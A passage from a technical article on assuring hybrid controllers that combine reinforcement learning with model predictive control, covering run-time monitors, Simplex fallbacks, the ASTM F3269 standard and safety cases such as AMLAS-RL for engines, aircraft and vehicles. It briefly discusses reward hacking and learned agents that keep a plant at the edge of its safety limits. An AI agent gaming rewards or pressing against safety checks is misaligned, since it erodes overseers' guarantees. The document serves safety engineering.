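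*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested something closer to a hybrid controller in simulation. An RL-trained network flew a model of the X-62A at a set altitude, heading and speed, and a safety filter could change its commands to avoid collisions and stay within a permitted area. The researchers designed the filter with a simpler model, then tested it on one based on flight measurements. This is a useful check for model mismatch, although both models leave out anything the flight tests did not measure.

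Learned agents have also flown the real X-62A in the US defence research agency's Air Combat Evolution programme. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft can take part in live air-to-air engagements, but without realistic sensors or uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested learned control of a fast jet without much of the difficulty of predicting what other aircraft will do.

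An aircraft's terminal set also depends on the limit the filter enforces. Level flight is enough to stay above an altitude floor over flat ground, but an aircraft flying straight will eventually leave any permitted area, so the backup has to circle. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the circle is 4.7 km across, and the filter must always leave that much room. Circling is safe only until the fuel runs low, so the assurance case also needs a plan for landing.

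### Freeway traffic

A traffic controller sets speed limits or the signals that admit cars from slip roads, and its plant is the whole road network. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour arrive at a slip road, and the motorway can accept only 900 without becoming congested. The queue grows by 300 cars an hour, so a slip road with room for 50 fills in ten minutes. After that, the controller has to let either the motorway become congested or the queue block the streets behind it. No terminal set can satisfy both limits while demand stays this high, so the operator has to decide in advance which limit the controller should relax.

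Dabiri, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Learning-Based and MPC-Based Control for PWA Systems* why road networks are difficult for MPC. Traffic behaves differently when it flows freely and when it is congested, so a useful model switches between simpler models. If each of ten road sections can be in either condition, a ten-step plan has up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Dabiri and colleagues note that most existing ways of combining RL with MPC do not address this switching, and many still leave the MPC with the same large problem. RL could simplify the MPC's problem by proposing which sections will be congested. The controller would still need to reject any proposal that leaves the MPC without a valid plan.

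A bad signal setting mostly causes delay, and the operator can return to a fixed timetable, so the immediate danger is smaller than in a vehicle. But the controlled system includes the drivers. If the controller succeeds in holding back cars at one slip road, some drivers will switch to another, which may make the controller's model inaccurate.

### Which vehicles are easiest to assure

| Setting | Safe fallback | Main uncertainty in the dynamics | Other people to predict |
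|---|---|---|---|
| Train on protected track | Stop and wait | Brakes and grip on the rails | Few, since signalling separates trains; level crossings are an exception |
| Car on a closed track | Stop, or follow the centre line | Tyres near their limit | None |
| Car in traffic | Stop, although others may hit it | Tyres and weather | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, continuously |
| Ship | Hold position or turn away, if power and space allow | Wind, current, cargo and water depth | Few and slow, but over several minutes |
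| Aircraft | Level flight or circling, until fuel runs low | Usually small within the tested flight conditions | Few in controlled airspace |
| Freeway network | Fixed signal timetable | Drivers' response to congestion and signals | All drivers, as part of the plant |

Trains look like the best place to start. They have a simple fallback, their safety condition can be written in one line, and the signalling system already keeps most other traffic away. A car in traffic can stop in a shorter distance, but its safety argument depends on a prediction of human behaviour that nobody can prove. Developers of road applications might therefore start where other traffic is absent or tightly controlled, such as on a test track or in a closed depot.

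None of the studies described here reports a hybrid controller certified for routine service. The studies used simulations, scale models and supervised tests, and some of their safety layers do not use MPC. A manufacturer could have had such a controller certified without publishing the details. In aviation, the manufacturer would have needed a special agreement with the authority, because the draft standard for machine learning still does not cover RL.

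## Monitoring the controller in operation and handling changes

The evidence for a hybrid controller describes the plant and the policy as they were when engineers tested them. In service, injectors wear, sensors drift and the plant reaches states that the tests did not cover. A run-time monitor checks whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold. It has to detect a failed assumption early enough for a fallback to take over.

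### Signals that reveal a failed assumption

| Assumption | Signal | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error stays within its bound | Difference between the measured state and the one predicted a step earlier | A sensor with a steady error |
| The MPC finds a valid plan in time | Solver time, solver status, and any planned excess over a softened limit | A plan that is valid only because the model is wrong |
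| The policy stays within its training range | Distance from the training data, or disagreement within an ensemble of networks | A condition that no sensor measures, such as a wet road |
| The policy rarely needs correction | How often the safety layer changes a command, and by how much | A fault that brings the plant near no limit |

The MPC already predicts the next state, so the prediction error costs almost nothing to compute. A single error above the assumed bound means that the guarantee no longer applies. Slow wear first causes a small shift in the average error, which a monitor can detect by adding up errors over many cycles. If $e_k$ is the error in cycle $k$, in standard deviations, the monitor computes

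$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + e_k - 0.25).$$

While the average error is zero, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back to zero. If wear shifts the average by half a standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.25 a cycle and passes a threshold of 40 after about 160 cycles, or 13 seconds at 1,500 revolutions a minute. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, false alarms would be more than 150,000 hours apart on average. With a threshold of 10, the monitor would detect the shift in three seconds but raise a false alarm about every three minutes. Real errors are correlated, so engineers should set the threshold from recorded data.

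Checking each input against its training range is simple but misses unusual combinations of inputs. For example, an engine may have run at low speed and at high boost pressure during training, but never both at once. The disagreement test of Frauenknecht and colleagues can catch such cases, and the region it accepts grows as the networks train on more data. Their theory assumes that retraining never makes the networks worse within the region already accepted. Developers should check this assumption after each update.

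The monitor should count how often the safety layer overrides the controller, because a good safety layer can hide a faulty one. *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control* (Schierman, Neal and colleagues) reports a study by NASA and a contractor that added large false increases to the fuel command of a simulated aircraft engine. The engine's protection logic blocked them so well that the engine ran almost normally, so anyone who looked only at the engine's behaviour would have missed the fault.

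In another test, the fuel command slowly fell during take-off. This broke no limit, so the protection logic did not intervene. The monitor compared the engine's pressure ratio, an indication of thrust, with the value that the backup controller would have achieved. It switched to the backup when the ratio fell below 90% of that value, about nine seconds after the fault began. With a threshold of 98%, the monitor would have switched sooner, but Schierman and colleagues expected sensor noise and model error to cause false alarms at that level.

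A monitor can also predict the plant's motion without using the MPC's model, which avoids that model's errors. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues fit a polynomial to the most recent states and extend it into the future (*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, 2024). Their error bound grows steeply the further ahead the monitor predicts. In the simplest version, which assumes constant speed, a car that may brake at 8 m/s² could be 1 m from its predicted position after half a second and 36 m away after three seconds. Higher-degree polynomials follow smooth motion better, but the bound does not cover sudden changes such as an emergency stop.

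### Simplex and run-time assurance

Run-time assurance means checking an unverified controller during operation and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in an F-16, which then fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

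The Simplex architecture, a common form of run-time assurance, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, trusted backup and uses a decision module to switch between them. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller based on the older 747's control laws keeps it within the earlier design's limits.

Engineers can derive the switching rule in three steps:

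1. Find the recoverable set, the states from which the backup controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.
2. Calculate how far the plant can move before the backup takes effect.
3. Shrink the recoverable set by that distance, and switch when the plant leaves the smaller set.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes switching to a backup controller as a common technique. For the car that should hold 28 m/s, the one-line policy can serve as the backup, and it keeps speed errors between −2 and 2 m/s on moderate hills. Full acceleration and a descent can together add 2.5 m/s², or 0.25 m/s in a 0.1 s step, so the decision module must switch at an error of 1.75 m/s. If detection and switching take three steps, it must switch at 1.25 m/s.

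Hobbs and colleagues also give a less cautious rule, in which the monitor predicts the next state under the proposed command and switches to the backup controller only if that state is outside the recoverable set. If the set cannot be computed, the monitor can simulate the backup controller instead, as model predictive shielding does, but a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and model error.

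Returning control to the policy too early makes the two controllers alternate rapidly. If the backup takes over at 1.75 m/s and returns control just below that speed, the policy may immediately accelerate the car back to 1.75 m/s. If the backup waits until the car slows to 1 m/s, it keeps control for about 1.1 seconds on a flat road.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a controller that is hard to verify, such as a nonlinear MPC, by checking each proposed plan at run time instead of verifying the controller itself. If a new plan fails the check, the plant continues with the last one that passed. Checking a plan requires a simulation of fixed length, which is much easier to verify than an optimiser, so the developer could concentrate the high-integrity work on the checker, the stored plan and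 the final backup.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for this architecture. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but expects that parts may suit crewed ones. According to NASA, the working group began after the FAA learned of NASA's research on coordinating several monitors in one aircraft.

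The ASTM standard treats the learned policy as a "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted parts. An input manager checks the data, a safety monitor determines which function should have control, a switch gives control to that function, and one or more recovery functions act as backups. The designer must set a trigger threshold inside the real limits and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM also recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate.

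The system may operate only where both a monitor and a backup work:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{recovery}} \cap D_{\text{monitor}} .$$

If the monitor can detect faults from 1,000 to 2,000 revolutions a minute but engineers have verified the backup only from 1,200 to 1,800, the engine must stay within the narrower range.

The trusted parts need the high integrity level because safety depends on them whenever the policy fails. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing staff, explains that these parts need the level that the bounded function would otherwise have needed. If a wrong fuel command could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup all need level A. The policy's quality still matters, and ASTM warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

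*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the monitor or the backup controller, the design no longer guarantees safety. The nearest-neighbour engine monitor described earlier avoided part of this problem by running on a separate real-time controller.

### When the monitor and the backup share a sensor

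A separate processor does not help if every part relies on the same wrong measurement. Suppose the generator engine's pressure sensor drifts until it reads 5% low. A true peak of 200 bar then appears as 190 bar, so the rule that cuts the fuel above 190 bar acts only once the true pressure has reached the 200 bar limit. An MPC that plans for measured peaks of 195 bar allows true peaks of 205 bar. The backup controller does not reduce the fuel either, because it uses the same reading.

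If such a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and always leads to an excess, excesses occur at 80 times the permitted rate of $1.25\times10^{-7}$ per hour. The monitor would have to catch almost 99% of these faults in time, however good the policy and the MPC are.

A second sensor of the same type may drift in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor to reduce such shared failures. On the engine, the monitor could compare the pressure reading with the crankshaft's acceleration. It could also check the sensor during a cycle without fuel, when it can calculate the expected peak pressure from the inlet pressure and the cylinder's dimensions.

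The designer must also decide what the backup may do after a sensor fails. A ground collision system with a faulty attitude reading might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. The F-16 system therefore does not intervene when it detects a failure in a subsystem it needs. An engine's backup can simply cut the fuel, which requires no pressure measurement. Schierman and colleagues assumed in their tests that all sensors worked, so their results do not cover sensor failures.

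### Fitting the solver and the fallback into 80 milliseconds

At 1,500 revolutions a minute, the two revolutions of a four-stroke cycle take 80 ms, or 0.11 ms per degree of crankshaft rotation. Suppose the controller measures the pressure until 50 degrees after the piston's highest point, and the next injection starts 20 degrees before the next firing. The controller then has 72 ms between the two. An invented schedule could look like this:

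| Task | Time allowed (ms) | Finished by (ms into the cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the combustion | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Check the sensors and estimate the state | 1 | 6.6 |
| Compute the policy's proposal | 1 | 7.6 |
| Run the MPC solver, with a forced stop | 40 | 47.6 |
| Check the plan | 5 | 52.6 |
| Choose the command and send it to the injector | 1 | 53.6 |
| Reserve | 24.2 | 77.8 |

The same schedule fits only up to about 2,250 revolutions a minute. That is enough for a generator running at constant speed, but a vehicle engine would need a faster solver or a shorter horizon. The fuel cut after a pressure peak above 190 bar should bypass the solver, because it needs only one comparison.

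The average solving time is of little use here. The engine needs 45,000 solutions an hour, so a solver that overruns once in a million attempts does so every 22 hours. To keep pressure excesses caused by overruns within the engine's limit, the fallback may fail at most once in 360,000 uses. The fallback has three stages:

1. **Continue the last valid plan** with its next input.
2. **Switch to the backup controller** when the stored plan runs out and the plant is in the terminal set.
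3. **Go to a safe state.** The generator engine cuts its fuel and stops. An aircraft has no such state in flight, so its backup has to work until landing.

Stage 1 needs a feedback correction that ordinary MPC software may leave out. Replanning normally corrects small errors, but a stored plan is not updated as the car drifts from it. On hilly roads, the car's speed could drift 0.5 m/s from an uncorrected plan in ten steps, while the tightened limits allow for only 0.4 m/s. The controller must therefore add the correction that the proof assumed, which is $-0.5$ times the deviation from the planned speed.

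The right response to a solver failure also depends on its cause. After an overrun, the old plan is still valid if the latest prediction error was within its bound. If the error exceeded the bound, the old plan is no longer guaranteed either, and the controller should switch directly to the backup if the plant is still in a state that the backup can handle. The monitor should check the error directly rather than rely on the solver's report, because a nonlinear solver may report that no plan exists when it has only failed to find one.

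The backup should also run continuously in the background, which Schierman and colleagues call "shadow mode", so that its internal variables match the engine's current condition when it takes over. In their simulations, the handover caused no jump in fuel flow beyond the intended correction.

### What a slack variable does to the guarantee

To soften a limit, designers replace $g(x,u)\le 0$ with

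$$g(x,u) \le s, \qquad s \ge 0,$$

and add a penalty on the slack variable $s$ to the cost. If every limit on the state has a slack variable, a plan always exists as long as the inputs can respect their own limits. But the existence of a plan no longer shows that the plant will be safe.

Suppose the load request would require a peak pressure of 210 bar, and the MPC minimises $(p-210)^2$ with a limit of 200 bar on the pressure $p$. The result depends on the penalty:

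| Penalty | Planned peak pressure |
|---|---|
| $20s$ or steeper | 200 bar |
| $15s$ | 202.5 bar |
| $100s^2$ | 200.1 bar |

When a plan within the limit exists, a steep enough linear penalty has exactly the same effect as the hard limit. How steep it must be depends on the state, so a weight that is large enough at one load may be too small at another. A quadratic penalty allows a small excess however large its weight is, because the first fraction of a bar above the limit adds almost nothing to the penalty.

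The monitor should respond to any positive slack on the real 200 bar limit with the same fallback it uses for a missing plan. If the designer has instead softened a limit tightened to 180 bar, a slack of 5 bar uses up a quarter of the margin for model error. The plan may still be safe, but the proof no longer covers it.

### How well a learned monitor detects failures

Some monitors learn to recognise signs of an approaching failure. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) trains one on recorded runs of an RL agent, some safe and some unsafe. The monitor groups states if the agent's critic gives each action a similar value in all of them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then uses the groups visited so far to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval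 reaches 50%.

They tested it on 1,000 simulated runs of each of three tasks:

| Task | Violations detected | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Average steps left after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 1% | 104 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4.8% | 3 |

The first two results are good, although 99 detections without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of 3%. On the motorway, the monitor missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Some alarms left only one step to react.

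False alarms would be a bigger problem in service, where failures are rarer. If one journey in 100,000 led to a collision and the motorway rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 7,000 false alarms for every collision it detected. People may then switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues cite an F-16 pilot who said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to do so.

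SMARLA also needs examples of failure, and its training data contained more than 200 unsafe runs for each task. Damaging that many engines to collect data would be impractical, so an engine developer would have to rely on a simulator. The method currently handles only a fixed list of actions, and in the tests it ignored groups of states absent from its training data. It could give an early warning to an operator or a maintenance team, but these results do not support using it to replace a check on the pressure limit.

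### Wear and adaptation

A frozen policy avoids having to approve software that changes, but the plant still wears. The developer can choose an error bound wide enough to cover this wear until the next overhaul, which reduces performance somewhat. Alternatively, the controller can adapt a few parameters within fixed limits.

Suppose worn injectors deliver 11% less fuel than they should. A controller allowed to lengthen the injections by up to 15% can learn to lengthen them by 12%, which restores the right quantity. If a mechanic then fits new injectors and nobody resets the correction, the engine receives 12% too much fuel. The safety argument must therefore cover every permitted correction with both new and worn injectors, or show that the correction is reliably reset.

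Limiting the rate of adaptation gives the monitor time to detect a mistake. A correction that reaches its limit also shows that the engine has worn beyond the range that engineers assessed. Adaptation can also hide faults. If the pressure sensor drifts and the MPC's model adapts to the sensor's readings, the prediction error disappears while the true pressure keeps rising. The sensor check should therefore use a fixed reference.

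Schierman and colleagues contain adaptation by keeping it out of the controller that has to be trusted. Their advanced controller estimates thrust with a filter that tunes itself as the engine ages, while the backup is a conventional controller that does not rely on this estimate. Current aviation rules would still make such an adaptive controller difficult to approve.

### Which evidence an update invalidates

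The safety layer's proof survives a new policy, as explained earlier, and ASTM intends its 2021 edition to allow upgrades of the complex function with few changes to the approval. Some of the other evidence still needs renewal:

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | Proof of the safety layer; error measurements in the region they cover | Tests of the whole controller, override rate, solver times in the states the new policy visits |
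| New MPC model or error bound | Hazard analysis; raw measurements | Prediction errors, terminal set, proof of recursive feasibility, solver times |
| New sensor or actuator | Code reviews of unchanged software | Error bound, delays, sensor checks |
| New processor or compiler | Proofs about the mathematical design | Worst-case timing, and a check that the network and solver give the same results |
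| New monitor threshold | Policy training records | Detection time, false-alarm rate, coverage |

A new policy can also make the safety layer's remaining weaknesses matter more. In the earlier example, the policy gives one dangerous command every 10,000 hours and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of them, so the failure rate is $10^{-7}$ an hour, just within the generator engine's limit. If a new policy gives a dangerous command every 100 hours, the failure rate with the same safety layer rises to $10^{-5}$ an hour, 80 times the limit.

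The developer should therefore compare the override rates of the two versions before a full release. The new policy can first run in the background on existing machines, proposing commands that the machines do not carry out. This reveals strange outputs at no risk, but measuring how often the new policy drives the plant towards a limit requires a trial in which it controls a few machines. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous commands are still no more frequent than once in 10,000 hours, the trial must run for 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. Ten machines running day and night would take about four months.

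## Writing the assurance case

An assessor deciding whether to approve a controller, or an update to one, needs to know which conclusion each proof and test supports. Developers set this out in an assurance case, which many industries call a safety case.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a model's prediction error stays below 10%. Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test record or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. If no evidence can support a claim directly, developers break it into sub-claims, so the case takes the shape of a tree. They also list their assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving, such as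 that the operator will use only approved fuels.

A good case also records doubts, which specialists call defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. Suppose engineers claim that the prediction error stays below 10% because they saw no larger error in 3 million test cycles:

- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a later test on a hot day produced an error of 12%.
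- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty pressure sensor on the test bed.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but questions the step from it to the claim. If all 3 million cycles used fuel from one delivery, they show little about other fuels.

People who build a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore makes the search for defeaters part of the case, and suggests writing a countercase that argues for the opposite conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, the case is incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

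*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, the assumptions involved and the possible impact, especially when the team dismisses the doubt. For example, if engineers dismiss a doubt about fuel because the supplier guarantees the fuel's ignition quality, a reviewer who reads the record will know to reopen the doubt when the operator changes supplier.

### AMLAS-RL

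AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning components, has six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how a team builds the safety case alongside the component and returns to earlier stages when it finds a problem. The process produces 34 items of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component in an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

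AMLAS was written for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to RL:

| Stage | What the team does | What changes for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns them into requirements that developers can implement | They usually concern whole sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to label safe or unsafe |
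| 3. Data management | Specifies the data and justifies the choice | Three plans replace the datasets |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidates and selects one | The development log must include the reward function |
| 5. Model verification | Has an independent team test the selected model | The team follows its own verification plan and looks for reward hacking, meaning high reward from undesirable behaviour |
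| 6. Model deployment | Tests the component in the complete system and logs its errors | The log must cover the sequence of states that led to an error |

Stage 3 changes most because an RL agent generates its own data. The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how each training run starts and ends, and how the developers will track progress. The internal test plan sets out how the developers will compare candidate policies. The independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it.

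The original data criteria still apply, but mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the operating conditions and give the agent the kind of measurements it will receive in service. The training plan must also make the agent visit a suitable balance of states. Developers write the reward in stage 4, but it influences which states the agent visits and therefore the data that stage 3 is meant to control. The York researchers leave this problem to future work.

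### The simulated delivery vehicle

They demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. It has 48 range-sensor readings and enough energy for 250 time steps, and DDPG trains its policy. The vehicle must meet three requirements:

- It reaches the destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, where the goods may suffer damage.
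- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The independent team tested the policy from random positions and from positions close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 further runs, and a program used this model to calculate the chance of each outcome.

| | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Independent tests, random starts (500 runs) | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle (250 runs) | Simplified model |
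|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the York researchers advise going back to stage 3. The independent plan was worthwhile because the developers' own tests had found no problem.

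The other results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 runs, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from 57% to 63%, so the tests do not establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results include only averages. If 70% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and 30% spent 40, the average would be 15.5, but 30% of missions would break the limit.

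The published formulas for the simplified model also swap the labels for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results match the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint, but an assessor would have to check the formulas the program actually used.

These thresholds suit a demonstration but are far looser than those for certified machinery. If each delivery took an hour, a collision probability of 0.1 per delivery would be 800,000 times the generator engine's permitted rate of $1.25\times10^{-7}$ pressure excesses an hour. More runs of the same kind would not close the gap, because even 5,000 runs without a collision would support an upper limit no lower than about one collision in 1,700 missions.

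### SAFE-RL and other frameworks

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL, a framework for building safety cases for RL components. The framework links safety goals to questions for the developer and to the evidence that answers those questions. The paper demonstrates it on three RL applications, mainly involving small drones.

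AMLAS-RL is more useful for deciding who does what and when, while SAFE-RL's questions can expose gaps in work already under way. For example, asking what the policy does when a drone loses satellite navigation may reveal that training never included such a loss. A team could also use SAFE-RL's questions to write its AMLAS-RL verification plan.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (2026) puts more emphasis on standardised perturbation tests, which disturb the agent in controlled ways. In slides on the same process, Senczyszyn (2025) reports that adding wind to the training raised an agent's success rate from 55% to 95%. The change is simple, but it helps only with disturbances that the developers thought to include.

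All these frameworks concentrate on the learned component. In a hybrid controller, most of the argument should rest on the safety layer. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) presents such an argument for a neural network flight controller behind a safety filter. The argument is meant to satisfy two criteria in the US military's airworthiness handbook that are impractical to meet by verifying the network directly. It calls for 51 pieces of evidence, mostly mathematical analysis and reviews of the models. To show that the filter allows for enough wind, for example, the developer must supply a table of disturbance limits, a review of standards and literature, and an expert's assessment.

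### A worked case for an engine

Suppose a hybrid controller runs a hydrogen-diesel generator engine at 1,500 revolutions a minute. As in the tests by Bedei and colleagues, the agent may only add an offset to the requested load, and the MPC chooses the injections. Unlike theirs, this MPC has tightened limits and a terminal set. The top claim is that, with approved fuels, the pressure rise rate exceeds 10 bar per degree at most $1.25\times10^{-7}$ times an hour. The 10 bar limit is invented, and the hourly frequency comes from the earlier hazard analysis.

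| Sub-claim | Acceptable evidence | Permitted excesses an hour if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is right | Stress and fatigue calculations, tests to destruction | Must hold by design |
| The model error is bounded | Physical limits on fuel pressure and quality; errors measured across loads, temperatures and injector wear | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
| The MPC problem stays feasible | Proof of recursive feasibility for the problem as programmed, and an independent search for counterexamples | Must hold by design |
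| The solver meets its deadline | Worst-case timing on the production processor, tests of the forced stop and the fallback | $2.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| The agent can act only through the load offset | Review of every connection, a hard bound on the offset, tests with invalid and late messages | Must hold by design |
| The monitor catches a broken assumption | Deliberately introduced faults with measured detection times, including faults in the main pressure sensor | $5\times10^{-8}$ |

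The three rates add up to the permitted total, and adding them is valid even if the failures are related. The model-error share covers sudden errors that cause an excess before the monitor can respond. The monitor's share covers lasting faults that the monitor misses.

A limit on the pressure rise rate that protects the engine in a single cycle may not protect it over a year of operation. The engine completes 360 million cycles in 8,000 hours, and a cylinder head that survives an occasional cycle at 9.9 bar per degree may crack from fatigue if most cycles reach that rate. The developer also cannot simply copy a limit from another engine, because engines differ in what they can withstand. Chen and colleagues use 5 bar per degree for their HCCI engine, while at least one hydrogen-diesel research engine can withstand 20.

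The main worry about model error is that the tests contain the same mistakes as the model. Chen and colleagues use the same learned model to plan the injections and to simulate the engine. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing control methods, but it cannot show how much the model differs from a real engine. Physical limits provide more independent support. If a relief valve keeps the fuel pressure below 1,100 bar and the model assumes 1,000, the pressure difference can add at most about 5% to the planned amount of diesel. There would still be serious doubt about fuel that ignites more easily than any in the tests.

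**Feasibility.** A proof may describe a different problem from the one the software solves. For example, a programmer may have limited how fast the injections can change without exempting emergency reductions. The backup controller also needs a proof for the update interval it uses. *Learning When to Act* (2026) checks whether an energy function can rise between updates under its backup controller. One of its test plants, a simulated drone, fails this check at the chosen interval, and the researchers keep it to study behaviour beyond the guarantee. Good test flights at that interval could not replace the missing proof.

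Bedei and colleagues ran their MPC on a Raspberry Pi and the agent on a separate Linux computer, so timing measurements from their setup would be weak evidence that a production control unit can meet the deadline. Even on the right processor, tests may miss the hardest problems, because a retrained agent can request unfamiliar load patterns that need more solver iterations. Stopping the solver at the deadline removes this uncertainty but makes safety depend more on the fallback. The deadline gets only a fifth of the permitted total here, so the limit on fallback failures in the earlier timing example tightens from one in 360,000 uses to one in 1.8 million.

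**The permitted signal.** The agent may affect the MPC in ways that the design diagram does not show. An output that is not a valid number could crash the solver, so the software should replace it with an offset of zero. Later upgrades are a larger concern. For example, an agent allowed to adjust the MPC's weights as well as the offset could weaken a softened limit. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) also warn against skipping the safety check whenever the learned part's reported confidence is high.

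**The monitor.** The monitor may be unable to distinguish a healthy engine from a dangerous one, because both produce almost the same measurements. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose an injection is safe if the pressure sensor is healthy and unsafe if the sensor reads low. Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of allowing the injection when the sensor reads low and $\beta$ the probability of refusing it when the sensor is healthy. The value of $\delta$ measures how well the available data separate the two cases, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the operator accepts 1% unnecessary refusals, the monitor will allow the dangerous injection at least 89% of the time. Better software cannot change this. The engineers need another kind of measurement, or a margin wide enough to make the injection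 safe in both cases.

### Whether the learned part needs its own assurance

If all six sub-claims hold, the agent seems irrelevant to safety, because the MPC will respect the limit whatever offset it receives. Wan and colleagues work out when this reasoning is valid. For any learned controller, even one designed to cause harm, they prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta .$$

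Here $\Gamma$ is the probability that the estimated range of states ever fails to contain the true state, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the check at step $t$ makes a mistake despite a correct range, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the design-time proof, including the proof of the fallback. If the check is deterministic and correct, $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The bound has no term for the learned controller.

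The result holds only if no command can bypass the check and the check is reliable for all permitted actions at once. Suppose a filter tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5% of unsafe ones. If its errors are independent and an agent can keep proposing unsafe actions until one is approved, the chance of an unsafe approval is 40% within 10 proposals and 92% within 50. The engine's MPC avoids this problem because it computes the injections itself.

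The hardest condition to meet is that the probabilities must hold whatever the agent does. A physical limit on fuel pressure meets this condition, but an error bound based on recorded data may not, because the recordings cover only the states the engine reached under earlier policies. Wan and colleagues make the same point about error ranges calibrated on a single closed loop. The objection is therefore strong when physics supports the error bound and much weaker when the bound comes mainly from data.

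An agent can also keep the plant near the edge of the assumptions without breaking any rule. Suppose the model error exceeds its bound once in 1,000 hours, and that this causes a pressure excess only if the MPC is planning right up to its limit at the time. If an agent keeps the MPC at the limit 0.005% of the time, excesses occur $5\times10^{-8}$ times an hour, just within the share in the table. If a second agent keeps it there 20% of the time, excesses are 4,000 times as frequent. The proof is the same for both agents. The second also causes far more of the fatigue that made the limit doubtful.

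This can happen even when the training isn't at fault. The hydrogen-diesel agent, rewarded only for following the load, kept pushing against the MPC's limits. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) adds that the chattering described earlier can itself cause a violation.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that training with the filter in place reduces chattering. A penalty on corrections also discourages the agent from relying on the filter. But *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) points out that if the filter has softened limits, a worse proposal may increase the slack without increasing the correction. A designer who penalises corrections should therefore penalise slack as well.

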